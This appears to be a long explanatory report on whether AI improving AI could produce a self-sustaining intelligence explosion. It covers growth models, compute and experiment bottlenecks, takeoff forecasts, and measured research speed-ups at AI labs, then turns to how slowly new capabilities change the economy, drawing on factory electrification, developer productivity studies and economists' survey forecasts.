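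A company that raised the share from 50% by five percentage points a year would cross this threshold in the fourth year. At a share of 70%, each doubling takes 98.6% as long as the last, so the doubling after a six-month one would be about two and a half days shorter. The threshold is as sharp as Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction suggests, but the effects of crossing it are at first almost too small to measure, which is one way the singularity's arrival could be both an event and a process.

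Crossing the threshold would also be hard to detect because companies keep adding chips and staff, which speed up progress by themselves. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that AI could keep going with no growth in computing power, human labor or other outside inputs. They point out that people often confuse this with full automation. In the simple model, automating two thirds can be enough, and progress still slows down under full automation if β exceeds λ, a possibility Good ignores when he writes "unquestionably".

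### Estimating the exponents from history

Researchers can't observe λ or β directly, but they can infer the ratio from past growth. If software quality has grown at a steady rate, then *L*^λ × *A*^(−β) must have stayed constant, so λ times the growth rate of *L* equals β times the growth rate of *A*. The ratio λ/β is therefore the growth rate of software quality (*A*) divided by the growth rate of research input (*L*). If software quality tripled each year while research input doubled, the ratio would be ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6, and a fully automated loop would accelerate.

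Epoch AI calls this the conventional inference in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies it and finds that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. If so, the first systems that can fully automate AI development might produce far better ones within months, without more computing power.

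Some estimates of the ratio fall below one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central values of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision (with a range of 0.4 to 3.6) and 1.89 for language models.

OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If software improves threefold a year, the ratio of software growth to growth in research input is about 1.3 when the input is people and 0.9 when it is chips. The first ratio implies an explosion and the second a slowdown, so the forecast depends on whether researchers or chips did more to produce the progress.

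The method also assumes that λ stays constant. Past workforces grew two- or threefold a year, so they provide little evidence about λ when a workforce grows a thousandfold in a few months. Experiments often depend on the results of earlier ones, so a thousand times as many researchers could not run them all at once. If λ falls as the workforce grows, an explosion could be delayed or fail to start, even though the historical ratio is above one.

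### What slows the loop

AI systems that do research need chips both to run on and for their experiments. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest went on experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If a company multiplied its researchers by a thousand but kept the same chips, each would have a thousandth as much computing power for testing ideas. Better judgment about which experiments to run could make up for some of this, but nobody knows how much. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well labor can replace experimental computing was inconclusive.

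Chips may also be hard to buy. Demis Hassabis told Semafor in January 2026 that shortages of parts such as high-bandwidth memory were limiting how fast AI could grow. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, reports his view that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast", and that something else would probably run short after memory.

Some better algorithms are useful only to developers with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which a system's ability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the level of its algorithms and *T* is the computation used in training. Better algorithms then help only until *A* reaches *T*. If the stock of chips stops growing at that point, automated researchers could keep inventing better algorithms without building a better AI. This is a practical concern as well as a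 theoretical one, because evidence suggests that past algorithmic progress has mostly helped large systems.

Experiments also take time. Genewein and colleagues stress that even purely digital researchers working at superhuman speed have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. If a round of research takes six weeks of thinking and programming and four weeks of waiting, even infinitely fast researchers can make the round only 2.5 times as fast. Physical work, such as building factories for better chips, is even harder to speed up.

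How much the remaining human work limits research depends on how easily other tasks can replace it. The earlier limit, tenfold when people do a tenth of the work, holds only if every task is necessary in fixed proportions. Tadepalli's model gives a more general limit. If people do a share *h* of the tasks, unlimited AI labor can multiply research output by at most (1/*h*)^(1/(1−σ)), where σ measures how easily one task can replace another. With *h* at a tenth, the limit is tenfold if σ is zero. Other models of AI-driven growth put σ between 0.5 and 0.67, which raises the limit to between a hundredfold and a thousandfold.

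AI may also speed up only some parts of the research. Suppose training a system requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that process no longer needs any computing, the total falls by only half. Some processes also have natural limits. For example, chips that run at 50% of their maximum efficiency can at most double it. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", periods of self-sustaining acceleration that end when the easy parts are finished.

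Even with enough chips, developers may run short of good training data. Genewein and colleagues think simulations and AI-generated data might fill the gap, although repeatedly training a model on its own unfiltered output can make it worse. They also consider evaluation one of the most plausible practical barriers. An improvement loop requires a way to measure whether each new system is better than the last. Programming tasks provide a quick measure, but nobody has an equally fast test of general intelligence above the human level. Without one, the loop could stall or start optimizing the wrong thing.

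Finally, most improvements in algorithms don't help an existing system, so the developer has to train a new one, which takes time even if the idea came quickly. In the simple model with λ − β at 0.2, suppose retraining makes each doubling take at least a month. The doubling time would fall to one month after about 39 months and then stay there. This would prevent a finite-time singularity but not an explosion, since software would still improve about 4,000-fold a year.

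### Takeoff models

Takeoff models combine several of these constraints to estimate how long the loop would take. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), written for Open Philanthropy, was an early example. It defined takeoff as the period between AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could perform all of them. That period differs from the one between automated AI research and superintelligence, so their lengths are not directly comparable.

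Like Cotra's forecast, Davidson's model starts with the computation needed for training. The length of takeoff depends on how much more computation a developer needs to go from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them, and on how fast effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grows in the meantime. If the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective computation grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years. The growth rate rises during takeoff because AI does a growing share of research and because investors spend more as AI becomes more profitable. Tasks that still need people slow the rest of the work, as does the need to run computer experiments. Davidson's median estimate for takeoff was about three years.

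Because automation in this model is gradual, the speed-up starts before AI can do everything. Takeoff therefore looks less abrupt than in scenarios where nothing happens until the first fully human-level machine, and much of the acceleration may already be over by the time AI can do everything.

The AI Futures Project's model, which produces the group's dates for Automated Coder, divides research differently. Programming labor and computing power together determine how many experiments a company can run. Research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running, determines how much the company learns from them. An AI that writes perfect code may still test the wrong ideas, so automating programming does not automate research. Lifland's median estimate is that a top researcher has about four times the research taste of a typical one. If so, automating taste at the top human level could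 make progress several times faster without more chips.

Until August 2026, the group's model assumed that new algorithms took effect without any delay for retraining, which made the loop run unrealistically fast. The revised model simulates the leading company's training run, so new methods improve the AI only after the company has trained a system with them. This change made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and a very fast one less likely. The group can also now test policies that would restrict computing power for training.

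Lifland and Halstead use their judgment to adjust the results by hand for other delays and sources of speed that the model may miss. The model does not include AI that designs better chips or speeds up their production, so Lifland shortens takeoff to allow for this. Halstead adjusts in both directions. In the simulations, he caps the time from Automated Coder to TED-AI (AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks) at ten, five or two years, or leaves it uncapped, with equal probability. He also gives a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months, because real research may contain unavoidable steps that nobody has thought to model.

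### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI has already crossed the threshold. They split the strength of the loop into three factors and multiplied them together:

1. **The return to research.** This is the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research input. They assumed that both triple every year, so it equals one.
2. **The effect of better AI on research.** This is the proportional rise in research effort for each additional point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. They had almost no direct evidence for it.
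3. **The effect of better algorithms on AI.** Multiplying effective computation by *e*, about 2.7, adds around 6.5 points to the index.

The product exceeds one if the second factor is greater than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than about 15%.

They roughly estimate the actual figure from the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of 15%. They consider even this too high, because staff probably overestimate the benefit and labor is only one input to research. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, although the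 effect of each point seems to be rising.

The conclusion is sensitive to the first factor. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and research input still triples, the return to research is about 1.6 and the threshold falls to roughly 9% a point, which would put AI almost exactly at the threshold. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ by more than this, so the calculation cannot show which side of the threshold AI is on.

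Newer data might also change the second factor. By October 2026, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported a 12-fold gain, three times the April figure. If the index rose by about eight points in those six months, the pace the AI Futures Project assumes, each point would correspond to a gain of about 15%. But the two surveys covered different groups, and self-reports are not conclusive.

Tadepalli objects to treating research effort as a single quantity. In the simple model, enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one, so enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. To avoid this, Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that each chip produces on those tasks.

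Capability and efficiency both have to improve fast enough, because neither can replace the other. If only efficiency improves, AI needs very little compute for some tasks, but progress is still limited by the tasks people have to do. If only capability improves, AI can do more of the tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so the number of automated researchers stays fixed. Each requirement has its own version of the ratio λ/β, and an explosion needs both ratios to exceed one.

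Tadepalli calculates the efficiency ratio by dividing a growth rate of 0.92 by the growth of research staff, 0.86, which gives 1.07. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. He assumes that AI automates tasks in order of length and uses METR's time horizons to track its progress. He estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of the trend that came from more computing power, he gets a capability ratio of 3.45, well above one.

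These central values suggest an explosion, but only by a narrow margin. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates, and 49% met both conditions. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not.

He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose and the data come from years when people did most of the research. The more reliable result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower of the two ratios in 80% of the simulations. Improvement ran away in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Forecasters would therefore learn most about whether the loop will run away by finding out how quickly AI is becoming cheaper to run at a given level of performance.

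Tadepalli's model ignores the computing power needed for experiments, and that need could stop an explosion the model predicts. In the other direction, the model may understate what an AI with better research taste than any human could do, because it treats such an AI as merely more efficient.

Feedback loops that extend beyond software might produce runaway improvement even if software research alone does not. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that improve one another, with higher output also paying for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Tasks that still needed people did not prevent this if automation advanced quickly enough. The singularity here is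 mathematical, and the six-year estimate applies to an idealized system.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives separate odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress: about 50% for better software alone, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The loops more likely to sustain acceleration are also slower. A company can release better software within weeks, but a chip factory takes years to build. A forecaster could therefore be fairly confident that progress will eventually accelerate but doubt that it will do so soon after AI automates research.

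Most experts who gave dates for such an acceleration thought it unlikely this decade. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computation would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI capable of building its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts could all be right, because a successor built without human help might be only slightly better than its predecessor and take just as long to build.

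Superintelligence could arrive without recursive improvement. Genewein and colleagues treat recursive improvement as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside scaling, new kinds of AI and large groups of cooperating AI systems. They estimate that effective computation grows at least tenfold a year, combining yearly gains of 1.5-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from more investment and threefold from better algorithms. At that rate, an AI company that could run one human-level system could run a million six years later. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of people, so a million well-organized systems might qualify together even if none was smarter than a person.

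They don't claim to know whether the loop would explode, fizzle out or end up somewhere in between. Accelerating growth usually meets limits long before it becomes infinite, which produces an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows where that curve would flatten for AI. The explosion would be brief if the curve flattened just above the human level, but if it flattened a millionfold higher, it would look much like a singularity to anyone living through it.

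### How much AI has sped up research so far

Measurements of the present speed-up range from almost nothing to twelvefold, partly because they measure different things. METR's study of developers found the smallest speed-up, 1.04 to 1.2 times. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. The company also reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although more code does not necessarily mean more progress.

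AI could speed up programming a lot but research only a little. If programming takes 40% of a research project's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.4 times as fast. Even instant programming would make the project only 1.7 times as fast.

Some evidence suggests that AI is moving into the rest of the work. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. Halstead cites early results from another group in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers. How companies use their computing also suggests this shift. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal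 programming had grown 100-fold in six months, and companies do not usually divert scarce chips from experiments unless they expect a benefit.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organizational investment.

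At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement had sped up Google's development and improved its models (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, 2026). Google intends to keep humans in charge of the process because it worries about losing control, according to Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026).

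Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* ("Gemini 4 has made an enormous leap in quality") reports that Kavukcuoglu attributed the gains largely to investments and bets made six or seven months earlier, with no big, sudden change. Much of the work he was praising must therefore have been under way before the October report, and he did not say that the loop took off in the intervening weeks. He also gave no figure and did not explain how the company uses AI to improve AI.

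The accounts are compatible if AI is helping to keep progress steady. As ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort each year to stay on the same trend, and AI may now be supplying some of that effort. In that case, AI contributes a good deal even though the index shows no acceleration. The October statement is still the better evidence, because it refers to a measured trend. Kavukcuoglu was speaking for a company that planned to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI, and had nervous investors to reassure.

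| Evidence | What it measures | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff surveys | Staff's own estimates of their productivity | 1.25 times, then 4 times seven months later, then about 12 times in October 2026 | Self-reported, from different groups |
| METR study of developers | Programming speed | 1.04 to 1.2 times | People who expected AI to help were less likely to take part |
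| METR survey of technical workers | Workers' own estimates of their productivity | 1.4 to 2 times | Self-reported |
| METR investigation at Anthropic | Rise in benchmark scores | 1.9 times as fast, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI | The share due to AI is a guess |
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Internal index of capability | No significant speed-up | The company's own index |
| Google DeepMind's chief, November 2026 | His own assessment | Self-improvement behind recent gains | No figure |

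Anthropic and Google DeepMind may differ because one uses AI more effectively than the other. Even so, a speed-up of any size would not show that the loop sustains itself. If one generation of AI makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the next generation also makes it twice as fast, progress is quicker than before but no longer accelerating. For the loop to sustain itself, each improvement in AI must raise the speed-up enough to bring the next improvement sooner. Testing this requires repeated measurements with the same method, along with the amount of computing power and the number of researchers each time. No company has published such a series.

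### Acceleration in AI research alone

The loop needs only skill at AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which affect economic output. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends only on the narrow abilities.

They think that acceleration in narrow abilities is more likely in the near term. It would probably be concentrated in work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming, mathematics and optimizing algorithms, where an AI can try thousands of ideas and keep the ones that succeed. Progress could be much slower where feedback takes months or depends on human judgment. An AI company's software might then improve explosively by the company's own measures, while its product becomes only somewhat better at running a hospital.

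The difference might not last, because an AI searching for better benchmark scores could discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning after release, which would improve its other abilities too. Without such a discovery, a forecaster could correctly date an intelligence explosion among machines and still predict the transformation of everything else decades too early.

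## From capability to a changed economy

Suppose an AI system can write the letters that hospital doctors send after appointments as well as the doctors can. Before this can affect the economy, a company has to build a product that can read medical records and work with the hospital's software. The hospital has to buy it, and doctors have to trust it enough to use it. Managers then have to rearrange the working day so that doctors use the saved time to see more patients, which may require more rooms, equipment and nurses. Regulators and insurers have to decide who is responsible when a letter is wrong. Economists will find an effect only once the hospital treats more patients, or treats the same number for less money.

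Some of the steps between a new capability and a changed economy can overlap. A product can reach millions of users in weeks, but a new law or a new building takes years, so the date of the transformation depends mostly on the slow steps. Advanced AI has not yet gone through all the steps, so forecasters rely heavily on evidence from earlier technologies.

### The delay in electrifying factories

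In 1987, the economist Robert Solow pointed out that companies were investing rapidly in computers while measured productivity grew slowly. The Stanford economist Paul David (1990) explained the puzzle by comparing the computer with the dynamo, an electric generator. The light bulb dates from 1879, but according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3% of homes had electric lighting around 1900, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories.

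*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) compares the spread of electricity in American manufacturing with growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the labor and capital used to produce it. Manufacturing TFP grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Electricity already supplied just over half of the power in manufacturing when this surge began in 1919, and it supplied nearly 80% in 1929.

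The gains came late because early adopters switched to electric power without redesigning their factories. In a plant designed for steam or water power, heavy overhead shafts and belts carried motion to the machines. Many owners attached electric motors to sections of the existing shafts, an arrangement called group drive, because it did not pay to replace plants that still worked. The large savings came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Without the shafts, owners could put up lighter, single-story buildings and arrange the machines to follow the flow of materials. They could also alter one department without shutting down the whole plant.

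Factories also needed cheap electricity, which depended on politics as well as engineering. State regulation of utilities largely replaced regulation by town governments, and utilities linked their networks into regional systems with large central power plants. Electrification gained momentum only after 1914–17, when the price of power fell substantially in real terms.

Labor became more expensive at about the same time. The First World War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Companies had more reason to use each worker well, and a favorable investment climate let them build new plants. David and Wright attribute the surge in productivity to these largely independent developments coinciding. An engineer who fully understood electric motors in 1900 could not have predicted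 from that knowledge that productivity would rise sharply around 1920.

The example of electrification supports a delay of decades for AI, but the length depends on the starting point. The surge began forty years after the light bulb, but only about twenty years after electric motors reached 5% of factory drive in 1899. If the release of ChatGPT in 2022 corresponds to the light bulb, the equivalent surge would begin around 2062, or around 2042 if it corresponds to the factories of 1899.

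The surge was also smaller outside the factories. Over the decade, TFP rose 76% in manufacturing and 14% on farms. In the private economy as a whole it rose 22%, or about 2% a year.

### How far diffusion sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor extended this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They describe electricity and the internet as normal too, so by "normal" they do not mean minor. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

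In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan divides the path from laboratory to economy into invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces methods and capabilities, innovation turns them into products, and diffusion includes early adoption and, later, changes to organizations, laws and norms. Each stage has its own speed limit and kind of evidence. For example, benchmarks measure capabilities, but only economic indicators can show whether organizations have adapted.

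The slides also show how misleading a count of users can be. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours involved it. Narayanan puts the resulting rise in labor productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that an hour of work with AI is 25% more productive than one without it. At that rate, even if people used AI in every working hour, the result would be a one-time productivity gain of 25%.

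Slow adoption could also hold back capability. Narayanan argues that AI systems can no longer rely on learning from the internet and now have to learn by doing, which requires people to use them. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades to develop.

Critics have objected to the word "normal". Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still seems pretty abnormal. *AI is not normal technology* accepts many of the points about slow diffusion but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. These objections concern the size of the change and mostly don't dispute its timing. Narayanan expects a transformation comparable to the industrial revolutions, spread over decades.

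He and his colleagues restated the position in November 2026, when they announced a research organization called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit its effects more than the speed of progress in capabilities. They contrast this with the view that superintelligence will remove these bottlenecks, which they call "technological determinism" and attribute to many chief executives of AI companies.

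Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. If AI improving AI is already close to a self-sustaining loop, as some of the estimates suggest, this exception could start to matter within a few years. Even then, Narayanan does not think the two dates would merge, because he does not expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

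AI differs from electric motors in two ways that could make the delay much shorter. First, a developer can release a better model overnight to people who already own the devices they need, so the early steps can take almost no time. Second, Sarma and colleagues suggest that sufficiently capable AI could help deploy itself. In the hospital, an AI could write the software that connects it to the records, train the staff and draft the new timetable.

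Self-deployment is the stronger of the two arguments because it applies to some of the slow steps, though it applies less well to others, such as passing a liability law, winning the trust of patients or building a power plant. Suppose the delay would normally be thirty years, and AI can do twenty years of that work ten times as fast. The delay then falls to twelve years, ten of which AI could not speed up. New companies might shorten it further by organizing themselves around AI from the start, as the owners of new factories did with unit drive in the 1920s.

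### How bottlenecks weaken the gains

The same arithmetic applies to a single job. If AI does 30% of a job ten times as fast, that part shrinks from 30 hours in every 100 to 3. The other 70 hours remain, so the job takes 73 hours and is done about 1.37 times as fast. As in AI research, the work humans still do limits the overall speed-up. Making AI even faster at the same 30% could not raise the speed-up past 1.43, but having AI do 60% of the job at the original tenfold speed would raise it to 2.17.

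Software development is the best place to look for this pattern, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined public records with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, then compared how the two developers' activity changed.

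The table shows the estimated effect of using all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| What the developers produced | Amount, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
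| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, while releases of finished software rose by 30%. With each generation of tools, releases similarly grew less than the amount of code written. Autocomplete alone raised lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%.

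Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, which is low enough that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of human work.

A simplified version with one stage shows how restrictive an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 is. Suppose writing code and reviewing it are equally important and developers spend half their time on each. If AI makes code unlimited but developers review no more than before, output rises by only 26%. If they spend all the saved time reviewing, output rises about 2.5-fold. Most of the benefit therefore comes from reorganizing the work, much as it did when factory owners moved to unit drive.

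Even the extra releases may not have benefited many users. Demirer and colleagues also examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has increased on the first three but hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four, and a growing share fail to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover good ones; the data are consistent with both explanations.

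The study could miss real benefits because it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and omits software that companies write for their own use. An AI tool might save a company a great deal of money on such software without producing a public release. The study is also observational, so it could overstate a tool's effect if developers adopt the tool just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

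Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* gives an earlier and smaller estimate. It reports that AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024, with all of the gain going to experienced programmers. Less experienced programmers used AI for more of their code, 37% compared with 27%, so measures of adoption would have wrongly suggested that they benefited more.

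### US employment and productivity

Any effect of AI is still hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations in national statistics. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives the recent baselines. US output grew by about 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025. Labor productivity was growing by 1.9% a year and total factor productivity (TFP) by 1.0%. The labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62% in February 2026, down from 62.6% in January 2025, but it had been falling for two decades. For comparison, the computer boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 percentage points to annual TFP growth.

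Studies of particular groups of workers have found larger effects, but they disagree about the cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no larger in companies that had adopted generative AI, so something else may have caused it. Other researchers found that the overall mix of occupations was broadly stable and that wages in highly exposed sectors had not fallen.

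Estimates of what AI will add to productivity growth also vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects realistic near-term adoption to add about 0.07 percentage points a year, because most of the tasks exposed to AI are low in value, can't yet be automated reliably, or both. The OECD, a research organization of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labor productivity growth in highly exposed countries. Over ten years, the lowest of these estimates would raise output by about 0.7% and the highest by about 14%. The estimates use different measures of productivity, but that explains little of the gap.

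### What economists expect from much better AI

None of this evidence covers AI that can do most jobs. Karger and colleagues asked people to imagine such AI and then forecast the economy. Their survey therefore deals directly with the delay between capability and economic effect, whereas the gap between HLMI and FAOL in the survey of AI researchers was accidental.

The survey covered five groups: 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describes the participants as "leading economists". That description is generous, since only two of the 69 came from the list of well-known economists, and about 3% of the experts the team contacted completed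 the survey. The team weighted the economists' answers to correct for the shortage of senior and North American participants.

Participants read three scenarios for AI in 2030. An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone was using it. The last column gives the economists' median forecast of annual growth for 2025–2029 if the scenario comes true.

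| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Write literature reviews like a capable PhD student; do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; drive a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks; cut years of research to months or days | 14.0% | 3.3% |

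The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, but their median growth forecast, taking all three scenarios into account, was 2.5% a year, barely above the recent rate. The two answers are consistent because forecast growth differs so little between the scenarios. Weighting the growth forecasts in the table by their probabilities gives almost exactly 2.5%. If the probability of rapid progress rose from 14% to 50%, and the other two shrank in proportion, expected growth would rise only to about 2.8%.

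The other groups expected more growth from rapid progress, especially by mid-century. For most results, Karger and colleagues combined the AI industry and policy groups into one group called "AI experts". The 2050 growth figures are averages for 2045–2049.

| Group | Growth in 2050, all scenarios | Growth in 2050, rapid progress | Labor force participation in 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
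| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

By the economists' figures, rapid progress would make the US economy about 25% larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be. That gain is large but far below the tenfold rise in growth that some writers use to define a transformation.

The effect on work would be easier to see. Economists expected labor force participation to fall to about 59% by 2030 and 55% by 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. If it progressed slowly, they expected a fall to 59.2% by 2050, mostly because the population is aging. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2 percentage point difference to AI. In a population of 270 million people aged 16 and over, that is about 11 million fewer people in the labor force, which they round to 10 million. The calculation assumes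 that slow progress has no effect on participation and the population stays the same size.

Under rapid progress, economists also expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of wealth by 2050, up from 71% in 2023. They expected labor's share of income to fall from 55% to 45%. Someone who judged the transformation by inequality might therefore date it earlier than someone who looked only at growth.

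The forecasts imply very slow adoption. Economists estimated that generative AI would assist with 24% of work hours in 2030 under rapid progress, even though AI would by then surpass people at most tasks, and with 62% in 2050. Superforecasters expected only 33% in 2050. (Some of the missing hours could belong to jobs that no longer exist, since work that AI does alone is not an hour of assisted human work.)

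To explain their forecasts, economists most often cited the long delays before electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, an aging population, and shortages of energy, chips and data centers. Under rapid progress, they forecast TFP growth of 2.0% a year for 2030 and 2.5% for 2050. The first figure equals TFP growth across the whole private economy in the 1920s, so economists expect machines that outperform people at most tasks to raise productivity, at first, about as much as factory electrification did.

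The survey displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have kept their forecasts too close to it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that economists were treating AI as a way to speed up existing work, when fleets of robots could operate without the building designs, shifts and layers of management that exist because of human workers. David and Wright's history somewhat supports this objection, because group drive also looked like a modest improvement to existing work.

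The ranges around the medians are wide. Under rapid progress, the typical economist gave an 80% chance that growth in 2050 would be between 1% and 7%, and that labor force participation would be between 45.5% and 61%. An economy doubles in about ten years at 7% annual growth and in about seventy years at 1%.

### What the experts disagree about

Cunningham (2025) had argued that people who disagree about AI's economic effects disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion.

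The economists' raw answers suggest that their growth forecasts differ more because of the growth they expect under rapid progress than because of how likely they think rapid progress is. The middle half of them put the probability of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%. Because rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to expected growth, that difference in probability changes a growth forecast by about 0.13 points. When all of them assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts still ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%, a difference of 1.6 points.

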